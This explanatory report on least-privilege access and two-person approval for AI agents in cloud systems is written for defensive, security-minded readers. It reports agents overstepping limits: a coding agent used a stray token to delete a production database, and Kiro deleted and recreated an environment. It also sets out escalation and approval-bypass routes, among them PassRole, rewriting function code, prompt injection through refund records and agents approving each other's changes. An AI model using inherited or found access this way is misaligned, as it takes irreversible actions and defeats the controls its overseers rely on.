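# Least-Privilege Access for AI Agents in Cloud Systems: Inherited Permissions and Two-Person Approval

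## How cloud systems decide who may do what

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line or a database connection. Engineers now use agents on their companies' cloud systems, the rented computers and storage that products run on. An agent often runs with the permissions of the engineer who started it (its deployer), which is the simplest way to give it access. The agent can then do everything the engineer can, including making changes that the company meant a second person to approve.

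Least privilege means that each person or program holds only the permissions its present job needs. Two-person approval means that someone other than the requester must agree to a sensitive change. Both are old ideas in computer security, and cloud providers built tools for them before agents were common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) observes that agents reach resources through access controls designed for people and services.

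In a hypothetical company, an engineer named Ana looks after the production systems, the ones customers use. Her role in the company's cloud account allows 60 actions on 300 resources. The nightly sales report has started to leave out refunds, and Ana asks an agent to fix the bug. The company requires a colleague, Ben, to approve any change to production before it takes effect. An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 began with a similar arrangement.

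### One request, from credential to log entry

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud system that determines which identities may do what to which resources. Suppose the company uses Amazon Web Services (AWS) and, before starting any agent, Ana wants to look at the settings of the program that builds the report.

Ana first needs a credential, the key or token that proves a request comes from a given identity. She signs in through the company's login system and asks for the production role. A role is a named set of permissions that someone can take on for a time. AWS gives her temporary credentials for that role, and the period in which they work is called a session.

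IAM then matches the credentials to a principal, the identity that the cloud system recognises as making the request. AWS's *How IAM works* includes users, roles and applications among the possible principals. Once Ana has taken on the role, the principal is her role session, rather than Ana or the role itself (AWS, 2025). The session has its own identifier, such as `assumed-role/production-engineer/ana`. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose principles security engineers still use, defines the principal as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". AWS attributes any request made with the credentials of Ana's session to that session.

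The request specifies an action (read the settings) and a resource (the reporting program). AWS adds information about the principal, the resource (such as any tags on it), and the circumstances (such as the time and network address). AWS calls all of this the request context.

IAM compares this context with the policies that apply. A policy is a short document whose statements each allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under a condition such as a start date. The policy on Ana's role allows her 60 actions, including reading settings, so IAM allows the request and the settings appear on her screen.

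Finally, CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records who made the call, what the call was and when it came. A refusal appears there as AccessDenied. *How an IAM Request Actually Gets Authorized*, a post on the decodeops blog, describes engineers who find that error even though their policy plainly allows the action. They mistakenly think that IAM checks a user, when it evaluates a request in which the user is one field.

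Logging an action also doesn't prevent it. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that designers rarely rely on a system that reliably records break-ins instead of preventing them, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it.

### Refusal by default, and the denial that always wins

AWS refuses every request that no policy allows. The main exception is the account's root user, the login that created the account. If any applicable policy denies a request, AWS refuses it even if other policies allow it.

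AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* describes a policy that allows all IAM actions whose names begin with "Get" or "List" and denies all those whose names end in "Report". AWS implicitly denies a request to create a new policy because neither statement covers it. It explicitly denies a request to fetch an access report, even though the allow statement also covers that action. Adding a second policy that allows both actions could permit the first request but not the second.

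Several kinds of policy can apply to one request. Within a single account, AWS works through them in this order:

1. **Denials.** AWS looks through every applicable policy for a matching denial. One is enough to refuse the request.
2. **Organization-wide policies.** A company can set limits on all the resources in its accounts (resource control policies) and on all the principals (service control policies). Where such limits exist, they must allow the action.
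3. **Resource-based policies.** These sit on the resource itself, for example on a storage bucket, and list who may use it. For most resources a permission here can stand in for one on the principal.
4. **Identity-based policies.** These sit on the user or role. If neither they nor a resource-based policy allow the action, AWS refuses.
5. **Permissions boundary.** This is a cap on what a particular user or role may do, whatever its other policies allow.
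6. **Session policy.** This is a further cap, which the requester can attach when obtaining temporary credentials. It lasts as long as the session.

Organization-wide limits, permissions boundaries and session policies only restrict the permissions that other policies grant, so they are well suited to giving an agent fewer permissions than its deployer has.

A resource-based policy can bypass a boundary or session policy if it names the role session itself. The permission then goes directly to that session, and a boundary or session policy that merely omits the action does not block it. Both caps still apply if the resource-based policy names the role instead, and an explicit denial works in either case. An old bucket policy can therefore allow an action that the caps appear to rule out, so an assessor has to read the policies on sensitive resources as well as those on the agent.

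Encryption keys and roles are stricter than most resources. A key's own policy must allow the principal, and a role's trust policy determines who may assume the role. When a request crosses from one account to another, AWS requires both accounts to allow it.

Google Cloud also denies access by default. Its allow policies grant principals roles on a resource or on the project or folder above it, and a matching deny policy overrides them. Microsoft Azure grants access through role assignments, which each combine a principal, a role and a scope. A deny assignment blocks an action even if a role assignment allows it.

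Refusing by default makes mistakes safer and easier to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the principle to E. Glaser in 1965, compared faults in two kinds of system. If a system works by granting permission, a fault tends to refuse somebody who should have access, and that person complains. If it works by listing exclusions, a fault tends to let somebody in, and nobody may notice. The same holds for the policies a company writes. A company could let Ana's role do everything except the twenty operations it fears most, and AWS would enforce those denials, but any operation nobody thought to deny would stay open. Denials therefore work better as an extra safeguard than as the main way to limit access.

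### Least privilege

Default refusal determines what happens when nobody has granted a permission, and least privilege determines how much to grant. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Ana's access should therefore depend on the task at hand, not on her seniority or the company's trust in her. She may need wide access on Monday to repair a database and hardly any on Tuesday to correct a report. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

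Ana's production role falls far short of this standard. Parkinson and colleagues treat a permission as a pair, one operation on one resource. If each of her 60 actions applies to each of the 300 resources, the role carries 18,000 permissions, and repairing one report needs very few of them. Excess on this scale is common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a cloud vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a count of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. They note that the excess persists because people mostly leave the extra permissions unused. An engineer does not try out actions across 300 resources, but an agent might, so habit no longer offers much protection.

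For many organizations, least privilege is also a formal requirement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must apply and many companies adopt. Control AC-6, *Least Privilege*, allows users and "processes acting on behalf of users" only the access necessary for assigned tasks. An agent running for Ana is such a process, so an auditor can already object if it holds all 18,000 permissions.

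The older practice, in which an administrator sets permissions once and reviews them occasionally, is harder to apply to agents because their needs change from task to task, and sometimes in the middle of one. Scientists and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety restated the principle to account for this. They said an agent should have the minimum access for its current task and context, with limits that change as the task does. Any wider access should be explicitly authorized, not inherited from broader permissions assigned at deployment. Read strictly, that last point rules out the way Ana's agent gets its access.

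### Two keys and two people

Least privilege gives little protection when the job itself is dangerous. Somebody at Ana's company has to be able to change production, and a permission the job requires can still be used to do harm. For such cases, Saltzer and Schroeder described separation of privilege, the principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. They credited the observation to Roger Needham, who made it in 1973, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the launching of nuclear weapons as examples. This works only if different people, programs or organizations hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

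One person can sometimes satisfy separation of privilege alone. A login that requires Ana's password and a code from her phone has two conditions, and Ana can meet both. Separation of duties is the narrower rule that no one can complete a sensitive operation alone. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security from commercial bookkeeping in a 1987 paper. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, a 1990 paper by Nash and Poland, summarises the rule as splitting an operation into parts and requiring a different person for each. The purpose is to keep records accurate. A computer cannot check whether the goods on an invoice arrived, but fraud is harder if one employee enters the invoice and another confirms the delivery.

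The rule has two forms. In the static form, no one may hold both roles. Clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them, supervisors authorize payment, and no one does another's job. Nash and Poland read the 1987 paper as describing this form, and objected that in real offices a purchasing officer with time to spare helps the clerks with a backlog, but never verifies an invoice he entered himself.

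That is the dynamic form, in which no one may play both parts in the same transaction. Nash and Poland credit it to a later draft by Clark and Wilson. In their own version, a user may carry out a step on an item if the user has authority for that type of step and has carried out no other step on that item. The system enforces this by attaching to each item a record of who did what.

Nash and Poland also foresaw that staff would borrow each other's passwords to get around the rules if the rules stopped all work. This could happen over lunch, when the only authorized person in the office might be the one who did the previous step. They proposed letting another qualified user repeat the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, so that the first user could do the later one.

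At Ana's company, a static rule would let Ana write changes and Ben approve them, but not the reverse. A dynamic rule would let both of them write and approve changes, as long as neither approves their own. Small engineering teams generally need the dynamic rule because everyone on them writes code. Under either rule, the system compares identities, on the assumption that different identities belong to different people.

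Two controls in NIST's catalogue apply here. AC-5, *Separation of Duties*, requires an organization to identify the duties it must separate and set its access permissions to match. Its stated aim is to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so two people who conspire can still defeat it. Ben's approval corresponds more closely to dual authorization, AC-3(2), which *AC-3 Access Enforcement* also calls two-person control. Two authorized people must approve a command before the system executes it, and the organization decides which commands need this approval. Separate NIST entries cover dual authorization for deleting backups and wiping storage media. AC-5 and AC-6 are in NIST's baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. AC-3(2) is in none of the baselines, so a company can meet its baseline without having two-person control.

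IAM policies can directly express the static form, in which one role may write, another may approve, and nobody gets both. The dynamic form depends on who wrote a particular change and who agreed to it, which an ordinary request context does not include. Companies usually keep that information in the code-review tool where Ben presses the approve button. When a request to change production reaches AWS, IAM evaluates the principal, the action, the resource and the circumstances. Ben's answer affects the result only if somebody has built a way to include it in that evaluation, or has given only the reviewed route permission to change production.

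## How an agent comes to hold its deployer's permissions

If an agent's requests carry Ana's credential, AWS treats them as Ana's. The agent can then use her 18,000 permissions, though nobody at her company decided to give it that many. Permissions that an agent has only because it runs with its deployer's credentials or role are called inherited permissions. An engineer can pass them on without noticing.

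An agent can get its deployer's permissions by seven common routes. They differ in which credential the agent uses and in how much an investigator can later learn from the log. Some give the agent more permissions than its deployer has.

### Credentials on the engineer's laptop

A coding agent such as Claude Code or Kiro usually runs on the engineer's own computer and has a shell, so it can run the same commands as the engineer. When Ana signed in this morning, her login tool left temporary credentials on the laptop. They may be in a file in her home directory or in environment variables, which are settings that every program started from the same terminal receives. AWS's command-line tool checks a fixed list of such places and uses the first credentials it finds. If the agent runs `aws s3 rm` to delete a stored file, the tool signs the request with Ana's credentials, just as it would if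 she ran the command herself.

AWS evaluates the request as coming from the principal `assumed-role/production-engineer/ana`. CloudTrail records the deletion of a stored file only if the company has turned on logging for data events. If it has, the entry contains that principal, the laptop's network address and the command-line tool, and it would be the same if Ana deleted the file by hand. This is impersonation, because the agent acts under Ana's identity and AWS receives no other. Google Cloud's and Azure's command-line tools also keep a login on the machine, where other programs can use it.

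Ana's laptop may well hold more than one login. Engineers commonly keep several named profiles in their AWS configuration file, one for each account or role, and switch between them with a single option. The agent can do the same. Temporary credentials expire, but a tool can often use Ana's active login to fetch new ones without prompting her, so in practice the agent keeps its access for as long as that login lasts.

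### Tool servers

Many agents reach cloud systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. AWS hosts one called the AWS MCP Server, which includes a tool that can call any of more than 15,000 AWS operations.

Ana lists the server and a profile in a configuration file, and a small program on her laptop signs each request with that profile's credentials. AWS explains that the server checks the signature, marks the request as having come through it, and forwards it to the relevant service. That service then applies Ana's existing IAM policies. AWS built it this way because customers did not want to maintain a separate set of permissions for AI. An agent can therefore do through the server whatever Ana could do directly, unless somebody writes a policy that treats marked requests differently. Ana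 also chooses the profile, and AWS notes that developers often choose their administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role.

Calls through the server leave a better record than shell commands do. In AWS's sample log entry, the principal is still the developer's session, but three other fields contain the server's address, `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`, so an investigator can separate the agent's requests from the developer's. However, AWS classes these calls as data events too, so CloudTrail leaves them out by default. The address is also missing whenever the agent runs a command in the shell instead, and most coding agents can use either.

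The server used to have its own permissions, and a company could block it by denying `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`. According to AWS's troubleshooting page, that denial no longer has any effect, so assessors should look out for policies that still rely on it.

Companies and engineers can also run MCP servers themselves. A server on Ana's laptop takes its credentials from the same configuration file. Unless someone has changed the server's code to identify itself, its requests look to AWS like ordinary requests from Ana. The server's code and every library it uses can access her credentials. AWS gives the example of a server with one altered library, which reads sensitive files and copies them to an attacker. The permissions that the engineer gave the agent allow each of those reads.

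### Hosted agents and the roles they run under

On a hosting service, the agent's credentials come from a role instead of somebody's laptop. On AWS's service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, whoever sets up an agent chooses its execution role, and the agent makes requests with temporary credentials for that role. That person can still grant far more access than the agent needs, since the easiest role to choose is one that already exists, such as the role of the application the agent will work on. AgentCore's settings cannot narrow the role for a single run. The agent's code can request a more limited session, but it can still use the full role.

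Here the principal is a session of the execution role. CloudTrail records that session but not whoever gave the agent its task. If Ana, Ben and a trainee use the same hosted agent, their requests look alike in the log. The trainee can also use the agent to take actions that the trainee's own role does not allow. Some tokens can identify both the agent and the person it acts for, but an execution role alone does not.

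To choose an execution role, Ana needs the AWS permission `iam:PassRole`, which allows her to attach a role to a service. The service then acts with that role's permissions. Google Cloud's counterpart is `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`, which allows someone to attach a service account, an identity made for programs, to a virtual machine or other resource. Cloud systems need a mechanism like this because every program has to get its permissions from somewhere, but the mechanism also gives a principal a way to use permissions it does not hold.

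Suppose Ana's role allows her to create functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand, and to pass any role in the account. It does not allow her to change other people's permissions. An agent with her credentials could write a short function, attach an administrator role to it and run it. When the agent creates the function, AWS checks that Ana may create functions, that she may pass this role, and that the role's trust policy allows the function service to assume it. AWS does not check whether Ana has the role's permissions herself. The function then runs as a session of the administrator role and can change anyone's permissions.

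CloudTrail has no separate entry for passing a role. The entry for the function's creation contains Ana's session and the role's identifier. The function's later actions appear under the administrator role, so an investigator has to link them to the creation entry. Google Cloud's audit log likewise records the service account as the principal for whatever a program does using that account.

Ana's task gives the agent a similar way to gain permissions. AWS checks PassRole when someone attaches a role, but not when someone replaces the code of a function that already has one. If the sales report runs as a function, the agent has to replace its code to fix the bug, and the new code will run with the report's role. That role may be able to read every customer's payments, which Ana cannot. Removing the agent's PassRole permission would not prevent this. An assessor therefore needs to know which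 programs an agent can rewrite, as well as which roles it can pass.

### Consent to a connected application

Agents that run on another company's platform often get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act on their account in another without sharing a password. The user agrees on a consent screen that lists the scopes, or kinds of access, the application requests. The application then receives a token, and often a second one that it can use to renew the first for weeks or months.

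Scopes can be very broad. Google has one for its whole cloud platform, which covers viewing, editing, configuring and deleting the user's Google Cloud data. IAM still applies, so a token with this scope cannot exceed the user's permissions, but it can use nearly all of them. On GitHub, an application that uses this kind of consent to read a private repository needs a scope that also lets it write to every repository the user can write to. The consent screen has no narrower option for an engineer who wants an agent to look at only one project.

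The service treats requests made with the token as the user's own. Its log records the user and sometimes the application's identifier. The user's consent also remains in effect after the task ends. Ana may have connected an agent in the spring to summarise code changes and forgotten about it, while its token still works.

### Secrets the agent finds

An agent that can read files can read any passwords, keys and tokens in them. A provider treats whoever presents a token as its owner, so an agent that uses one gains the owner's permissions, and the log records the agent's actions under the owner's name. The owner might be a build system, or a colleague who has since left. The agent may then hold permissions that its deployer never had, and an investigation will probably start with the wrong person.

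PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database this way. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Jer Crane, the head of PocketOS, says in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent found an unrelated Railway token and used it to send a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

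PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Crane told heise online (*AI agent deletes data*) that Railway's token creation process gave no warning that the same token could delete production data. The most recent backup PocketOS could access was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

Railway's own version of events does not name the customer but agrees on the mechanism. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's systems accepted the request just as they would have accepted one from a command-line tool or an automated build. The token covered the customer's whole account, the widest access Railway offers. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the choice of scope obvious, but maintains that the right scope existed. His own description makes that doubtful, because he says tokens can cover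 an account, a workspace or a project, down to a single environment, but describes none limited to certain operations, such as editing domains. A token for the production project alone might still have allowed the deletion.

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident, but only in its dashboard. Anyone who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, while a request sent directly to Railway's programming interface, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the interface, which Tom's Hardware took as something of an admission of fault. Other companies may have the same gap, since confirmation boxes and waiting periods are often built into web pages that agents mostly do not use.

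Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its own MCP server. The user picks the projects on a consent screen, and no token stays on disk. Abdelwahab says an agent cannot "go rogue" through this server because it offers a fixed set of tools. The fixed set rules out some operations, but the agent can still use a permitted one on the wrong project. The restriction also helps only if the old token is no longer on the laptop.

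Newer models may be less likely to go beyond the access they were given. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is less prone to breaking out of a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. But a key in a readable file would still be available to whichever model the deploying company uses next, so removing the key is a more reliable fix.

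### Sub-agents

Agents often start sub-agents to do parts of a job. On a laptop, a sub-agent normally runs inside the parent's program or as a new program that the parent starts. Either way, it gets the same environment variables and can read the same files as the parent. On a hosting service, it runs under the same execution role. The cloud system treats them all as one principal, so the activity of ten sub-agents appears in the log as a single session.

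A sub-agent that Ana's agent starts only to read error messages can therefore also delete the database. This is a poor arrangement because the sub-agents with the simplest jobs are often the ones that read web pages and other material from strangers. AWS describes agents that obtain separate, limited credentials for each tool they connect to, and a developer could avoid the problem by doing the same for each sub-agent. Unless someone writes the code for this, the sub-agent gets all of the agent's permissions.

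### Judgement and speed

Broad permissions that engineers have held for years, mostly without disaster, are more worrying when an agent has them. AWS argues that companies chose those permissions with a person's judgement in mind. An engineer is allowed to delete any file in storage because the engineer knows which files matter, recognises a production system and can estimate what a deletion will do. An agent that inherits the permission works without that judgement. It can also make thousands of requests in seconds, so a mistake can spread widely before anyone notices.

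AWS gives several examples. An agent told to clear out temporary files might mistake production data for temporary data. One looking for savings might conclude that files in constant use are idle, and delete them. An outsider might also steer the agent through prompt injection, planting text that the model will treat as an instruction. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers on agent security, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker can do this without direct contact with the agent, by controlling something it will read. Ana's agent will read refund records, and if those include the customer's reason for the refund, any customer can write text that the agent will read.

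Excess permissions are less of a problem in an ordinary program than in an agent, because a reviewer can read the program's code and list the requests it will make. With an agent, the reviewer can list the tools but cannot tell which ones the model will choose or how it will use them. AWS concludes that a company should assume an agent could use every permission it has. Whoever sets the permissions should consider both what the task requires and how much damage the agent could do outside its intended task.

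The PocketOS incident supports the point about judgement better than the point about speed. The agent sent one destructive request, which a person could have typed almost as fast. But most engineers would have stopped to ask why a fault in the test environment called for deleting a volume. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and get help, whereas an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. He offers no measurements, and engineers sometimes make outages worse too. But AWS's conclusion can hold even if agents' judgement is generally no worse than people's. Ana's permissions reflect what her company knows about her, and it knows much less about how a particular model will behave in its systems. She can also run five agents at once but cannot watch them all closely.

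### Tracing the routes open to an agent

Whoever sets up or reviews an agent can trace in an afternoon how it gets its permissions. They should get this information from the systems involved, because the agent's own description of its access may be wrong.

1. Write down where the agent runs, who can start it and whether it has a shell. For a hosted agent, add its execution role.
2. From the agent's shell, ask the cloud system which principal it is using. On AWS the command is `aws sts get-caller-identity`. Repeat this for every profile in the configuration file.
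3. Open the tool-server configuration and note which profile or key each server uses.
4. Search every file the agent can read for keys, tokens and passwords. For each one, check with the provider what it allows, whatever its name suggests.
5. On each outside service, list the applications the deployer has authorized, with their scopes.
6. For every principal found so far, list the roles it can take on or pass to a service and the programs whose code it can change. Do the same for those roles, until nothing new turns up.
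7. Start a sub-agent and repeat the second step from inside it.
8. Make one harmless request by each route, then look for it in the log.

Ana's agent runs on her laptop and has a shell, and only she can start it. Her results might look like this:

| Route | What Ana finds | What the log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop credentials | The production role, and an old profile with administrator rights in a test account | Ana's session |
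| Tool server | The AWS MCP Server, set to the production profile | Ana's session and the server's address, if data events are on |
| Execution role | None, as the agent is not hosted | Nothing |
| Roles attached to services | Any role that the function service accepts, and the report's own role through its code | A session of the attached role |
| Connected application | Write access to all her code repositories | Ana's account, perhaps with the application's identifier |
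| Stored secret | A database password in the notes from last year's migration | The `migration` login, in the database's own log only |
| Sub-agents | Everything the parent has | The same entries as the parent |

The password is the easiest of these to overlook. A program that logs in to a database with a password does not go through IAM, so no IAM policy limits it and CloudTrail does not record what it reads. Ana can change the password and delete the old profile the same day. The production role will take longer, because she needs it for her own work.

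## How inherited permissions get round two-person approval

Ana's company requires Ben to approve every change to production. But her agent can change the sales report without his approval as long as it runs with her production role, because the company keeps its approval rule in one system and the permission to change production in another. The agent does not have to break into anything or exploit a fault in AWS.

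### The direct path to production

Companies usually build an approval rule into the route that changes normally take. At Ana's company, when Ben approves new code in the code-review tool, the code goes to a deployment pipeline. This is a program that tests the code and installs it using its own role. The pipeline rejects code that nobody has approved, so the rule holds for every change that goes through it.

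Ana's role can change production too. The company gave it that permission for emergencies, since the pipeline itself may be broken on the night a repair is most urgent. The rule then fails as follows:

1. Ana's role allows her to replace the code of the function that produces the sales report.
2. No policy on the role mentions approval. AWS therefore allows the request whether or not Ben has seen the new code.
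3. Ana hardly ever uses this permission outside emergencies. She knows the rule, and she would have to explain herself if she broke it.
4. The agent makes its requests with Ana's credentials, so AWS allows it to replace the code as well.
5. The agent's task is to get refunds into the report. One command does that directly, while the reviewed route takes several steps and then a wait for Ben.
6. If the agent runs the command, the new code takes effect, and Ana is the only person who has had any part in it.

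Before Ana started the agent, ordinary changes went through the pipeline, and only her own restraint kept her from using her permission to make changes directly. The agent inherits that permission without her reasons for not using it.

An assessor can establish from the policies that the direct path is open. It is harder to predict how often an agent would take it, since that depends on the model, the task and the instructions. Ana can tell the agent about the rule, and it will probably comply most of the time. But her instruction is another procedure that AWS does not enforce. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall calls AI guardrails "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". The instruction can fail if the agent installs the code to test it, or if text in a refund record claims that Ben has already agreed.

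The direct path can stay open even after a company has automated its rule:

| Where the rule is | What it prevents | What Ana's agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A written procedure | Nothing by itself | Make any change that Ana's role allows |
| The code-review tool | Adding unapproved code to the shared copy | Install code straight from the laptop |
| The pipeline | Installing unapproved code through the pipeline | Send the change to AWS without the pipeline |

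To stop the agent in all three cases, AWS itself would have to deny the request, for example because Ana's everyday role could no longer change production.

People also bypass approval. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on Amazon's internal documents, attributes an outage of Amazon's shopping sites on 5 March 2026 to a production change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage. NDTV does not connect the change with an AI tool. The weakness is older than agents, but they are likely to expose it more often because each one may look for the shortest way to finish its task.

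An audit can easily miss the gap. An auditor who samples changes from the code-review tool will find an approval on every one, because changes made directly in production never appear there. To find those changes, the auditor has to list production changes in CloudTrail and look for any made by a principal other than the pipeline.

Inherited permissions can also defeat the two-person rule inside the code-review tool. Suppose Ben has twenty changes waiting and lets an agent signed in as him review them. Ana's agent proposes a change, Ben's agent approves it, and the tool records two people, although neither has read the code. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that the traditional assumptions behind multi-party authorization, its term for approval by several parties, do not work for AI agents. Using separate agents to take an action and review it is less secure than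 using separate people, because the agents may run the same model and share its blind spots, and one sentence in a refund record could mislead both. A similar problem arises if Ana's agent proposes a change from its own account and Ana approves it. A tool that only compares identities counts two, although Ana is the only person involved.

### Asking the deployer

Most coding agents can ask the user to confirm an action before taking it. According to its documentation, Amazon's coding agent Kiro can by default read any file in the workspace and run common read-only commands without confirmation, but it prompts the user before doing anything else.

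The company wants someone who did not ask for the change to consider it, so Ana's approval of the agent's command does not meet the two-person rule. Counting the agent and Ana as the two parties would be reasonable if the rule's only purpose were to have somebody read each command. But if Ana has misunderstood how refunds work, or has given the agent the wrong database, the command will contain her mistake and she will not notice it, though Ben might. A dishonest engineer in her position would approve the command anyway.

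The answer to the prompt also stays inside the tool. AWS receives the same request whether Ana considered it for ten minutes, approved it out of habit or had turned the prompts off, so no IAM policy can depend on which of these she did.

*Context Kubernetes* (2026), a paper on managing the company knowledge that agents use, surveyed four agent platforms, including AWS Bedrock. All four collect approval within the agent's own session or conversation. None requests approval through a separate channel, such as a message to a phone, or makes the approver prove their identity again. Such a platform has little evidence that Ana gave the approval, and even less that a second person did. The paper classes confirmation in the agent's interface as "soft approval" and gives sending an internal message as an example of its use. AWS's AgentCore can also enforce policies outside the agent's code, where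 the agent cannot bypass them, but those policies only allow or deny an action and do not pass it to another person for a decision.

The prompt is weak even as a check by one person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, each tester got a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

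The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and engineers may take more care with their own production systems. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its alternative to prompts. Still, its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment, as users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People may examine proposals more closely when they see fewer of them and each one covers more work.

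Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything.

An engineer can also remove approval prompts in Kiro, perhaps by accident. One example settings file in its documentation allows any command that begins with `git`, `npm` or `npx` to run without a prompt, along with calls to tool servers. `npx` can download and run a program, and one of the tool servers may be the AWS MCP Server. An engineer who copied the example could therefore remove the prompt from requests to AWS. The command `/tools trust-all` turns off all prompts. Kiro's safety advice is never to use it in production, and to use AWS credentials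 with minimal permissions while it is on.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most approval prompts with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it classes as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison was not an experiment, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

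A company may well prefer the classifier to a tired engineer, but the classifier does not replace Ben's approval. A classifier that looks for dangerous commands could let through a version of the sales report that counts refunds twice, because that error is not destructive. Anthropic recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which again leaves the decision with one person.

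### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS had an outage in which an agent reportedly used an engineer's permissions without a second person's approval. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times reported the outage on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources the system ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers normally needed a second person's approval for their changes, but not in this case.

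Amazon employees also told the newspaper about another recent incident, involving an older coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, but that the risk of errors made some employees doubt the tools were useful for most of their work.

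Amazon blamed the outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customers inquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the problem was access control, not AI autonomy, because an engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

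Both accounts describe an interruption to Cost Explorer in December and an engineer with wide permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved. According to TechTarget, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the interruption brief in the statement but did not give its length.

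The dispute over a second event is narrower than "entirely false" suggests. According to the newspaper, Amazon had acknowledged another incident but said that it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this incident took place in a part of Amazon outside AWS. If so, the newspaper was wrong about the division, but there was a second incident. AWS also used the plural when it told The Decoder that the new safeguards came "following these events", although that may just be loose wording.

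A more important conflict concerns the engineer's permissions. The newspaper's sources say AI tools normally receive whatever permissions the operator has. Amazon describes an exception, in which the engineer's role was broader than it should have been. Both could be true, since an agent that inherits a role also inherits any mistakes in it. If Amazon's description is complete, correcting the role would fix the problem. But if the sources are right, other agents at AWS also had permissions that nobody chose for them.

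Several facts that would settle the matter are not public:

- **The task.** Neither side has disclosed what the engineer asked Kiro to do. "Fix this error" and "rebuild this environment" would imply very different things about who chose the deletion.
- **The role.** Amazon has not described which permissions the role included, which of them were unexpected, or how long it had been that way.
- **The prompt.** AWS says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". The documentation page on permission settings comes close to this, with its exceptions for reading. However, Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a default mode that can run commands without asking for approval at each step. Both pages date from 2026, so they do not show how Kiro worked in December, or how this engineer had set it up. If Kiro did ask, somebody approved the deletion.
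- **The missing approval.** The company's rule may not have covered this kind of change. It may have applied only in the pipeline, as at Ana's company, or it may have depended on a limit in the role that someone had set wrongly.

Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, according to The Decoder, and says it reviews all its incidents this way. The Stack found that Amazon publishes a full report on only about one incident a year.

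### Whether the AI was incidental

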